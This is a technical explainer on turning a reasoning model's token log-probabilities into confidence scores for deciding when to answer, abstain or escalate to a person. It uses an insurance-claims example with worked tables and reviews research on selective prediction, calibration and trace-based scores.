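# Using token log-probabilities to decide when a reasoning model should answer, abstain or escalate to a person

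## What a token's probability is and how it can trigger abstention or escalation

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Engineers can turn these probabilities into a confidence score for the finished answer and have the system release the answer only if the score is high enough. The general idea, called prediction with a reject option, is much older than language models. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) put its age at about sixty years.

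Suppose a home insurer uses a reasoning model, a language model that writes out its working before it answers, to assess claims. Given a policy and a claim for a burst pipe, the model writes several paragraphs on whether the damage was sudden and whether an exclusion for slow leaks applies, then ends with the word "covered". The system around the model can release that answer, in which case the insurer pays without anyone looking at the file. It can also abstain by returning no answer, or escalate by sending the file to a claims handler, who decides the claim.

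Allianz already routes some insurance claims in roughly this way. According to its March 2026 company statement, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, software reads invoices and checks their fields against the policy, and uncertain cases go to human experts. Fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025. For food spoilage claims in Australia, the company also escalates potential rejections to experienced handlers, so the content of a decision can trigger escalation too. Allianz does not explain how its software measures uncertainty, so it may not use log-probabilities.

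### From raw scores to log-probabilities

At each step the model's network produces one raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose only three tokens have any real chance of coming next in the answer position: "covered" with a logit of 5, "excluded" with 2.5 and "partly" with 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 12.2 and 2.7, which sum to 163.3. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. In a real model the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens or more. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change the probabilities.

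Most software reports the natural logarithm of this probability, the log-probability:

log p(token | question, preceding tokens)

Taking the natural logarithm turns a probability of 0.99 into −0.010, 0.9 into −0.105, and 0.5 into −0.693. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and there is no lower limit. Exponentiating a log-probability gives the probability back. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Logarithms are convenient because they turn this product into a sum. If the answer were "not covered", with 0.9 for the first token and 0.99 for the second, the string would have a probability of 0.891 and a log-probability of −0.105 − 0.010 = −0.115.

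When the model reaches the word "covered", the preceding tokens, which are to the right of the bar in the formula, include everything it has just written about the pipe. That text is the reasoning trace. The answer span is the tokens that state the final answer, without the trace or formatting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, take a typical approach with one of their confidence scores. They average the log-probabilities of the answer tokens alone, but those probabilities are still conditioned on the trace. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, let the model reason up to a fixed number of tokens, insert the marker that ends its reasoning, and add up the log-probabilities of the answer tokens that follow.

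The 0.91 in the example is the probability that "covered" comes next in this text, after paragraphs that argue for coverage, not the probability that the policy covers the pipe. A model can assign 0.99 to a wrong word. To find out whether the probability still helps separate right answers from wrong ones, a team has to count how many answers are right and wrong at different probability levels.

### The selective rule, on ten answers

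Let s be an answer's score, with higher values meaning more confidence, and let τ be the cut-off. The system releases the answer if s ≥ τ and withholds it otherwise. One cut-off gives only two outcomes, so a system that both abstains and escalates needs something more, such as a second cut-off or a policy that sends every withheld claim to a handler.

Coverage and error rate describe what the rule does. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers by itself. The error rate, which the literature calls selective risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, write coverage as (C + E)/N and the error rate as E/(C + E), where the system releases C correct and E wrong answers out of N cases. If the system releases no answers, the error rate is undefined rather than zero.

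Here are ten invented claims, sorted by score, with the action at two cut-offs.

| Claim | Score | Model's answer | Cut-off 0.90 | Cut-off 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | correct | release | release |
| 2 | 0.97 | correct | release | release |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | release | release |
| 4 | 0.92 | correct | release | release |
| 5 | 0.90 | correct | release | release |
| 6 | 0.84 | correct | withhold | release |
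| 7 | 0.75 | correct | withhold | release |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | withhold | release |
| 9 | 0.58 | correct | withhold | withhold |
| 10 | 0.51 | wrong | withhold | withhold |

At a cut-off of 0.90, the system releases five answers, one of them wrong, so coverage is 50% and the error rate among answered cases is 20%. At 0.60, it releases eight answers, two of them wrong, so coverage rises to 80% and the error rate to 25%. With no cut-off, it would answer everything and be wrong 30% of the time. If the insurer escalates every claim whose answer is withheld, the 0.90 cut-off sends five claims to handlers, including three that the model got right. The system releases its answer to claim 3 at either cut-off, so no handler sees that claim.

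Plotting the error rate against coverage for every value of the cut-off gives the risk–coverage curve. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named the underlying trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. As the cut-off falls, coverage rises and the error rate "will usually also increase" (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*). In the table, however, lowering the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.75 reduces the error rate from 20% to about 14%, or one error in seven answers, because the extra answers released happen to be correct. With ten cases this is mostly luck, but an auditor should not assume that a higher cut-off is always safer.

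Small conventions also change the figures. Terven and colleagues release an answer only if its score is strictly above the cut-off. Under that rule, claim 5, which scores exactly 0.90, is withheld, so coverage drops to 40% and the error rate becomes 25%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses an uncertainty score, where low values mean confidence and the system answers at or below the cut-off. The cut-off must also be on the same scale as the score. Jurayj and colleagues describe their score as a sum of log-probabilities but test cut-offs of 0, 0.5 and 0.95. Such a sum can never exceed 0, so those cut-offs only make sense once the sum has been converted back into a probability.

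Neither coverage nor the error rate means much without the other. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% wrongly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% wrongly. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose comparing error rates at the same coverage. Allianz's 49.7% is close to a coverage figure, so it isn't enough to judge the automation without an error rate.

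Jurayj and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they gave thirty competition mathematics problems to two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1. With a cut-off of 0, the models answered every problem, and accuracy rose as they were allowed to reason for longer. With higher cut-offs, longer reasoning sometimes lowered the accuracy of the released answers, because more answers cleared the cut-off and the additional ones were right less often. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models had become worse.

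A better score can raise coverage and lower the error rate among answered cases at the same time, which moving a cut-off normally cannot do. Terven and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B trivia questions and then had it judge each of its own answers, taking the score from the logits of the tokens "True" and "False". They compared this filter with a selector trained on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. Both methods chose from the same answers. Over two cut-offs, the selector raised mean coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answered cases from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions the selector again did better than the filter, but under the study's scoring, which penalises errors, never answering would have scored better than either.

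### Ranking ability, calibration and guarantees

People can mean several things when they say a confidence score "works", and they often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

Ranking ability is how well the score places correct answers above wrong ones. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As the cut-off moves, the curve plots the share of correct answers that clear it against the share of wrong answers that do. In *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) interpreted the area for medical diagnosis as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a language model, it is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The ten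 claims contain seven correct answers and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Two correct answers score higher than the wrong answer at 0.95, six score higher than the one at 0.66, and all seven score higher than the one at 0.51. The correct answer therefore scores higher in 15 of the 21 pairs, an AUROC of 0.71. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

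Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a hundred predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should include eighty correct ones. It is a property of a population of answers, and no single answer can be well or badly calibrated. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share correct, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

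ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

If claims 1 to 5 go in one bin and claims 6 to 10 in another, the first bin has an average score of 0.946 and 80% correct answers, and the second has an average score of 0.668 and 60% correct answers. The scores are too high in both bins, and the calibration error is 0.107. If each claim has its own bin, the error for the same ten answers is 0.317. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn about this sensitivity to the choice of bins in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. A calibration error is hard to interpret if the bins aren't reported with it.

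A score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and the 60 correct ones all score 0.99 while the 40 wrong ones all score 0.95. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, and a cut-off of 0.97 would release all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. But the score is poorly calibrated, since every answer that scores 0.95 is wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports 0.7 and is correct 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every correct answer ties with every wrong one. The selective rule can't use this score to separate them, because a cut-off of 0.7 or below releases every answer and a higher one releases none.

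Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores what the scores mean. Geifman and El-Yaniv hold that an ideal score for selective prediction only needs to rank answers correctly. They seem to be right when the score is only compared with a cut-off. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. A team that sets its cut-off by counting errors on labelled claims can rescale the cut-off along with the scores and release exactly the same answers. Calibration becomes necessary when someone uses the score as a probability, as a handler does when reading "0.95" on a file, or as a team does when deriving its cut-off from the cost of a wrong payout.

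In Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for guaranteeing a maximum error rate, the user chooses a target rate and a small probability of failure, δ, and the method uses labelled cases to set a cut-off. The chance that the true error rate among answered cases exceeds the target is then below δ. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a target of 1% and δ = 0.001. On about 5,000 photographs that the method had not used, the classifier answered 78.6% and was wrong on 0.92% of those, or about 36 of roughly 3,900. These errors are consistent with the guarantee, which limits the error rate but does not ensure that the label for any particular photograph is correct.

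A few released answers without an error are weak evidence of a low error rate. At a cut-off of 0.96, the ten-claim table shows two released answers and no errors. Under the binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use, n released answers without an error allow a true error rate of up to b, where (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For n = 2 and δ = 0.05, b is 0.78. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 299 released answers without an error. The bound holds only if the team fixed the cut-off before looking at the results, and only for new cases from the same distribution as the labelled ones. An insurer that obtained its guarantee from burst-pipe claims and then starts to sell flood cover has no guarantee for the flood claims.

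## Choosing which tokens to score and computing the score

The earlier table supplied scores for its ten claims, but a team building such a rule has to compute its own from the log-probabilities of perhaps several thousand tokens. The team has to decide which tokens to use and how to combine their log-probabilities. Two teams that choose differently can get scores of 0.60 and 0.835 for the same model's answer on the same claim. At a cut-off of 0.80, the first team would withhold the answer and the second would release it, although neither made an arithmetic error.

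### From the raw output to the answer span

Suppose the model finishes its reasoning trace about the burst pipe and writes the line "Decision: not covered", with the first word in bold. The software has to find the end of the trace, skip the bold markers and the label "Decision:", read the log-probabilities of the two tokens in the answer span "not covered", and reduce them to one number.

The end of the trace is usually easy to find. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the mainstream reasoning models write a recognisable marker there. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 write a closing tag, and GPT-OSS writes a marker that opens its final message, so a single string operation can split the output. For a model without such a marker, the paper suggests a prompt that asks for the words "Final Answer" before the answer. Some outputs end before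 the reasoning does. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, gave a small reasoning model up to 8,192 tokens per attempt, and 17.7% of its attempts at competition mathematics problems hit the limit. Mallappa counted an attempt that ran out during its reasoning as wrong. A deployed system should withhold such a case, because it has no answer span and any score would come from whatever tokens were last.

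The search for the answer should begin only after the marker. A trace about a burst pipe may contain both "covered" and "not covered" several times while the model weighs the exclusion. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) wanted to find where in a trace the final answer first appears. Pattern matching gave them many false positives, so they used another reasoning model instead. Extracting the answer from the text after the trace was straightforward because the model marks it explicitly there, for instance with a box.

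In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) skip leading whitespace, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to reach the first token with content. If their code finds no such token, it uses the first one the model produced. That is reasonable on a benchmark, but in production it could attach a score to an empty answer. Failing to skip the formatting is worse, because the software would then score the bold marker before "Decision". The model writes that marker with a probability close to 1 whichever way it decides, so nearly every claim would pass the cut-off.

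*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) requires the score and the correctness label to refer to the same answer to the same question, a rule that catches most of these errors. The rule is easy to break by accident. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of models on multiple-choice questions, the software looks for the answer letter at the start of the response and, if it finds none, scans the lines from last to first. But it always takes the confidence from the first generation step. If a model opens with "Let us compare the options" and ends with "B", the software marks "B" right or wrong, while the score comes from the step that generated "Let". The paper notes that its two first-token measures do not give the probability of an answer line written after a chain of thought.

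"First token" also has two meanings in this literature, and two similar titles make them easy to confuse. *The First Token Knows* uses it for the first token of the answer, while *The First Tokens Matter*, which has language models debate each other, uses the plural for the opening of the whole response. In a reasoning model's output, these positions can be thousands of tokens apart. The trace might open with "Okay", and the probability of that word depends only on the prompt, before the model has done any work on the claim. Kong and colleagues leave out the first 5% of each response because the very first token has the same distribution in every run on the same prompt. Here, "first-token score" always means a score computed from the first answer token.

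### Reducing the log-probabilities to one number

Let the answer span have n tokens, and let pⱼ be the probability of its j-th token given the question, the trace and the answer tokens before it. The simplest score uses only the first:

first-token probability = p₁

Gabriel and Wang measure how concentrated the whole distribution is at that position. They take the K = 100 most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities to q₁, …, q_K so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy H. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K tokens are equally likely. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a score that rises with confidence:

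H = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

first-token confidence = 1 − H / log K

For the probabilities 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 in the burst-pipe example, H is 0.35 and the score is 0.92. The score should not be read as a probability, because two tokens at 0.5 each still score 0.85. A cut-off of 0.80 would therefore release an answer even when the model gave two options equal probability. The score also depends on K. With K = 20, the most tokens that commercial interfaces typically return, the burst-pipe distribution scores 0.88, so a cut-off chosen with K = 100 doesn't mean the same thing. The score also doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. If the system draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model will sometimes write "excluded" at 0.07, and the score will still be 0.92. Gabriel and Wang avoid this problem by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

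An answer-span score uses every token of the answer. The simplest versions are the sum of the log-probabilities and the equivalent product of the probabilities:

sum = Σⱼ log pⱼ

product = exp(sum) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Since every extra token can only lower the product, long answers tend to score worse. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes this built-in penalty, and exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean of the probabilities:

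length-normalised mean = (1/n) Σⱼ log pⱼ

geometric mean = exp(length-normalised mean)

The name of a score can be misleading, so an auditor should check the formula. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) use "answer joint" for the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, although "joint probability" normally means their product. They also test the arithmetic mean, which averages the probabilities without taking logarithms. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which tries to predict whether generated code works, includes two other scores, the lowest token probability in the response and the average gap between the most probable token and the runner-up.

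When the answer must be one of a fixed set of labels, a team can compare the labels only with each other:

normalised label probability = p(covered) / [p(covered) + p(excluded) + p(partly)]

Ma and colleagues apply the same form to the tokens "True" and "False" when a model judges its own answer.

The scores can differ widely for a single answer. Suppose the insurer also asks which exclusion applies, and the model generates "gradual water damage" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.99 and 0.98.

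| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.6 × 0.99 × 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of 0.582 | 0.835 |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.6 + 0.99 + 0.98) / 3 | 0.857 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Most of the remaining 0.4 of the probability at the first position might belong to "wear", the start of "wear and tear", which is a different exclusion. Once the model has written "gradual", the next two words follow almost automatically, so the insurer can learn very little from their high probabilities about whether the model picked the right exclusion. Both averages include these later words, which obscure the first token's low probability, and the effect grows with the length of the answer. For example, a token at 0.6 followed by nine at 0.99 has a geometric mean of 0.94.

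The product still reflects a doubtful token, but it also falls as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, so a long answer with no doubtful token scores about the same as the three-token answer whose first token was in real doubt. Neither problem arises if every answer is exactly one token long, because the first-token probability, the product, both means and the lowest token probability are then the same number. This is a good reason to ask for one-word answers wherever the task allows it.

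### Where each score goes wrong

Long names are a common case of the averaging problem, and Snel and Oh (2025) measured something similar in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked every invented passage, and recomputed the logits for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Entropy at the first token of an invented passage separated it from ordinary tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but for later tokens in the passage the AUROC was only slightly above chance. The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so a plain average would give most of its weight to the less informative later tokens. The passages come from longer responses such as summaries, and the strength of the first-token signal varied a lot between responses. Still, the pattern fits the arithmetic above and suggests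 that a team should not use the geometric mean alone for names.

A first-token score can also be low when the model is confident. Suppose the model gives "Covered" a probability of 0.48, "covered" 0.47 and "excluded" 0.05. It strongly favours coverage, but the first-token probability is only 0.48, and the entropy-based score is 0.81, lower than the 0.85 for a genuine tie. Adding the probabilities of the two spellings before computing the scores gives 0.95 for coverage and an entropy-based score of 0.96. This is simple when the insurer knows all the labels in advance, but much harder for open questions, where "NYC" and "New York" begin with different tokens and nobody can list every alias.

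Normalising over the labels can produce a high score even when the model gives all of them little probability. If "covered" has a probability of 0.018 and "excluded" 0.002, the normalised value for "covered" is 0.9, although the two labels together hold only 2% of the probability. The other 98% might belong to words such as "The" or "Based", because the model was about to write a sentence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports both the raw and the normalised probability, and describes the normalised one as removing the probability the model assigns to whitespace, punctuation and the opening words of reasoning. Its denominator includes only the labels in the list of top tokens that the interface returns, so if just one label makes the list, the normalised score is exactly 1, however small that label's raw probability is. A team that uses this score should therefore also log the total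 probability of the labels, and treat a low total as a sign that the software is reading the wrong position.

The first-token score can instead be too high when several answers begin the same way. A model that finds "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams" about equally likely may still give "John" a probability of 0.98. If the next token has a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.49, but the first-token score is still 0.98. The same thing happens with "covered in full" and "covered in part". Sometimes the team can fix this by treating the shared opening as formatting. If every answer to "Which section of the policy applies?" starts with "Section", the number that follows should count as the first answer token. This doesn't work for personal names, so the product or the lowest token probability is a safer choice for them.

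### The first answer token on short factual questions

Gabriel and Wang provide the most direct evidence for the first-token score. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on 1,000 factual questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. The models had no documents to consult. Gabriel and Wang prompted them to answer in as few words as possible, without explanation, and capped the output at 32 tokens. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, marked the answers right or wrong against lists of accepted answers.

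They compared the entropy-based first-token score with several alternatives. They measured agreement across samples by generating ten more answers to each question, with some randomness, and computing the share that matched the original answer. One version compared the text, while another, semantic agreement, used a separate language model to group answers with the same meaning, so that "NYC" could count as "New York". For stated confidence, they asked the model for a number from 0 to 100.

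| Score | PopQA, mean AUROC | TriviaQA, mean AUROC | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Semantic agreement | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement on the full text | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Agreement on the first word | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

The first-token score ranked first in five of the six combinations of model and question set. In the sixth, Qwen on TriviaQA, stated confidence was ahead by 0.002. When Gabriel and Wang resampled the questions, the first-token score's advantage over semantic agreement was statistically significant in three of the six combinations, so they claim only that their score matches semantic agreement. Part of the gap may also arise because agreement across ten samples can take only eleven values, so many right and wrong answers tie, which can lower the AUROC.

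The argument for the first-token score is stronger on computation than on accuracy. It needs one generated answer per question, while semantic agreement needs eleven and a second model to group them. The two scores also overlap, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.76, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average over the first-token score alone. Gabriel and Wang also checked whether their score was just picking out short answers. After they controlled for correctness, its correlation with answer length nearly disappeared on PopQA, but a weak correlation of about −0.18 remained on TriviaQA for Llama and Mistral.

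An auditor should not apply these figures to a reasoning model, because all the answers were short and factual and none followed a reasoning trace. In the burst-pipe case, the first answer token comes after paragraphs of reasoning that may already have determined the answer and raised that token's probability. Gabriel and Wang also did not test the product, the geometric mean or a "True"/"False" question, so their study does not show whether the first token is better than the rest of the answer span. An AUROC of 0.875 does not measure how many errors would get past a particular cut-off. On PopQA the models answered only 24% of the questions correctly, so even a strict cut-off could let through a sizeable share of wrong answers.

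The first token is much less useful for scoring long answers. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, averaged the highest probabilities at the first answer token of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On a set of questions that call for an explanation, the AUROC was 0.49 for both models, no better than guessing. An explanation can open with "The" whether or not the rest is true. When they instructed the models to answer in one word, the AUROC rose to 0.63 for the smaller model and 0.57 for the larger one. On Mintaka, a set of short factual questions, the same instruction raised the smaller model's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.72. The instruction is easy to try, but the one-word answer may differ from the answer the system would otherwise have released, so the team has to check that the two agree.

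Seo and colleagues also give a reason to distrust high AUROCs. They trained a classifier to predict whether the 8-billion-parameter model would answer correctly, using only an embedding of the question from a separate 22.7-million-parameter model. On ParaRel, another set of factual questions, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.71 for the larger model's own first-token confidence, mainly because some subjects were much harder for the larger model than others. When the training and test questions came from different subjects, the classifier's AUROC dropped to 0.58. A score that seems to detect wrong answers may therefore be detecting difficult topics. An insurer could check for this by computing the AUROC separately for pipe, storm and theft claims.

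### Scores over the trace itself

If the trace has already settled the answer, the trace is a natural place to look for doubt. Kong and colleagues argue that the tokens after the trace mostly summarise a conclusion the model has already reached, and that their high probabilities can hide what happened earlier. Ma and colleagues compared scoring only the answer tokens with scoring the complete output, including the trace, using both arithmetic and geometric means. They tested five open models, two of them reasoning models, on three sets of mathematics word problems. Scoring the complete output gave lower calibration error for every combination of model and problem set, although some of the confidence intervals overlapped. Individual tokens differed little between right and wrong solutions, but the small differences were consistent enough to add up over a long output. The study compares answers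 to different questions, so its results bear fairly directly on a rule that must decide which claims to release. However, the problems were mostly at school level, and the answers were single numbers.

Other scores use only part of the trace. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, looked at the opening tokens. They had GPT-4o-mini argue for and against the quality of student essays, and computed the mean, range, slope and other statistics of the log-probabilities over windows such as the first three tokens:

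opening-window mean = (1/k) Σ log p(token t), for t = 1 to k

GPT-5-mini then graded the arguments. The range over the first three tokens was often the best predictor of the grade, but no rank correlation exceeded 0.4. For one essay set, the median over the whole response did better on the supportive arguments. Severe failures, such as invented evidence, were easier to detect in supportive arguments (AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.76 on the two essay sets) than in critical ones (about 0.63). These figures probably overstate performance, because they come from the best of many statistics for each target. They also measure agreement with another model's opinion, and essay arguments have no correct answer to check it against. They are therefore weak evidence for using opening tokens to decide whether a claim is covered.

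The best-known trace scores come from DeepConf, a method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, designed for a different purpose. A model solves the same problem many times, DeepConf discards the traces that look weak, and the rest vote on the answer. It starts from a number for each position i in the trace, based on the k most probable tokens there:

token confidence Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j)

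When one token has nearly all the probability, the other candidates have very low log-probabilities, so the average is strongly negative and the minus sign makes Cᵢ high. With k = 3, the burst-pipe probabilities of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 give a Cᵢ of 2.22, while three equally likely tokens give 1.10. Cᵢ has no upper limit, so it needs a different cut-off from the one used for a probability.

DeepConf averages Cᵢ over overlapping windows of, say, 2,048 tokens. The lowest windowed confidence is the smallest of these averages:

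lowest windowed confidence = min over windows G of (1/|G|) Σ Cᵢ, for i in G

The idea is that one bad stretch can ruin a solution even if the rest looks fine, and an average over the whole trace would hide it. Fu and colleagues also score traces by the mean confidence of the lowest 10% of windows, and by tail confidence, which is the mean over the last 2,048 tokens. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-120B was right 91.8% of the time with a single trace and 97.0% with a majority vote over 512. Keeping the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence, and weighting their votes by that confidence, raised accuracy to 99.9%. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the same filter lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 traces per question and found that DeepConf-style scores changed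 the majority vote only marginally, except where keeping the top 10% left few traces to vote.

Without a vote the results are worse. Kong and colleagues picked the single most confident of 64 outputs, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a tail-confidence rule over the last 20% of tokens lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy to 61.9%. Choosing an output at random gave 65.7%. On problems that the model solved less than a fifth of the time, wrong outputs had a higher average confidence than correct ones. Kong and colleagues think that high confidence early in a hard problem often means the model has committed too soon, so they subtract it:

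consilience score = C_final − α · C_initial

C_initial and C_final are averages of the token confidence over windows near the start and at the end, and α is 3 in the main experiments. Computing the score over the reasoning alone, without the answer tokens, raised accuracy on the programming problems from 62.2% to 69.7%. But one Qwen model did slightly better with the full output, apparently because it kept reasoning in its code comments.

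A more basic problem with DeepConf's lowest windowed confidence is that favoring shorter traces can work better. In an October 2026 audit, Mallappa used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to generate 16 traces for each of 200 competition mathematics problems and 300 school-level ones, then tested how well each method ranked correct traces above wrong traces for the same problem. Ranking by length did better on the competition problems. It also did slightly better on the school-level problems, but that difference was too small to be meaningful.

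| Within-problem AUROC | Competition problems | School-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length alone (shorter ranks higher) | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, what remained was at chance on both sets. Length predicts the score partly because a longer trace has more windows, so the lowest of them will tend to be lower even if the model's confidence is no lower overall. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly cancel this effect if confidence varied randomly from token to token, but it drifts slowly. When Mallappa extended the measured part of a competition trace from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest windowed confidence fell by 0.74. With the same tokens shuffled to remove the drift, it fell by only 0.15. Many of the school-level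 traces were shorter than one window, so their score is just their average confidence.

The audit covers one small model, and only 31 of the competition problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, so the results on those problems are very uncertain. Mallappa accepts that DeepConf may do better with the larger models and harder problems where Fu and colleagues reported gains. Still, a team that wants to use a trace score should first show that the score works better than a token count.

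Trace length is a useful but unreliable signal of error. *U-Space* (2026) found that wrong answers had longer traces on all four of its benchmarks, with medians 1.33 to 4.79 times those of right answers, but the distributions overlapped too much to judge an individual answer by length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length alone reached AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.93 on a mathematics benchmark across eight models, including some not trained for reasoning. When the researchers applied the fitted signal to other benchmarks, its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22, and none of their other signals transferred as badly. For an insurer, a long trace may only reflect a long policy document, so a length rule that worked on pipe claims could send every commercial property claim to a handler.

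DeepConf, consilience and the audit all compare traces for the same question, but an abstention rule has to compare different claims, some harder than others. A score can be poor at choosing between two traces for the same claim and still be good at identifying difficult claims, or the reverse. DeepConf's voting gains and Mallappa's chance-level results therefore don't show how these scores would perform in the insurer's system, so a trace score is better treated as an extra candidate than as the default.

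### Matching the score to the answer format

The choices below are starting points for a team to compare on its own labelled cases. They are based mostly on the arithmetic and failures described above, because no study discussed here has compared all of these scores on one reasoning model.

| Answer format | Score to try first | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One label from a fixed list ("covered", "excluded", "partly") | Label probability, summed over spellings and normalised over the list | The labels hold little of the total probability, or some are missing from the returned tokens |
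| Short name or fact | First-token score, with the product as a second score | Several answers share the first token, or one answer has several spellings |
| Phrase of varying length, such as the name of an exclusion | Lowest token probability in the span | The geometric mean hides one doubtful token among predictable ones |
| Number or sum of money | Product over all tokens of the number | A doubtful later digit is invisible to a first-token score |
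| Explanation or letter | A separate one-word verdict, scored as a label | The verdict and the released text disagree |
| Program code or other long output without a short answer | Mean over the trace or the complete output, compared with length alone | The score mostly measures length and fails on a new type of case |

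## Getting usable log-probabilities from a deployed model

Every score in that table needs log-probabilities, and a team that uses a model through a provider's API may not be able to get them. A reasoning model can have log-probabilities for its reasoning trace, for the answer that follows, and for an answer given with reasoning switched off. As of late November 2026, a team can read all three from an open-weight model, whose parameters are published so that others can run it, but OpenAI's newest models return none of them.

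Log-probabilities obtained with reasoning off can't replace those obtained with reasoning on. Suppose the insurer lets the model reason about the burst pipe, gets "covered", and then asks again with reasoning off to obtain a score. The second "covered" may have a probability of 0.7, but the model gave that answer without reasoning. The score may still help identify doubtful claims, but the team has to test it as a separate signal.

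### Open-weight models

The software that runs a model computes the full probability distribution over next tokens at every step of both the trace and the answer, but how much of it the team sees depends on the server program. According to a forum discussion, *Add scores output from TGI*, Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference server can return the log-probability of each generated token and the most probable alternatives on request, but not normally the full logits. It can also return log-probabilities for the prompt tokens if the operator enables this at launch.

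Prompt log-probabilities let a team score text after the model has written it. The team submits the question, trace and answer as a prompt and reads the log-probability of each token given the text before it. It can also replace the answer "covered" with "excluded" after the same trace and compare their log-probabilities, even if "excluded" was not among the alternatives returned the first time. The software must split the text into the same tokens both times, or the values will belong to different positions.

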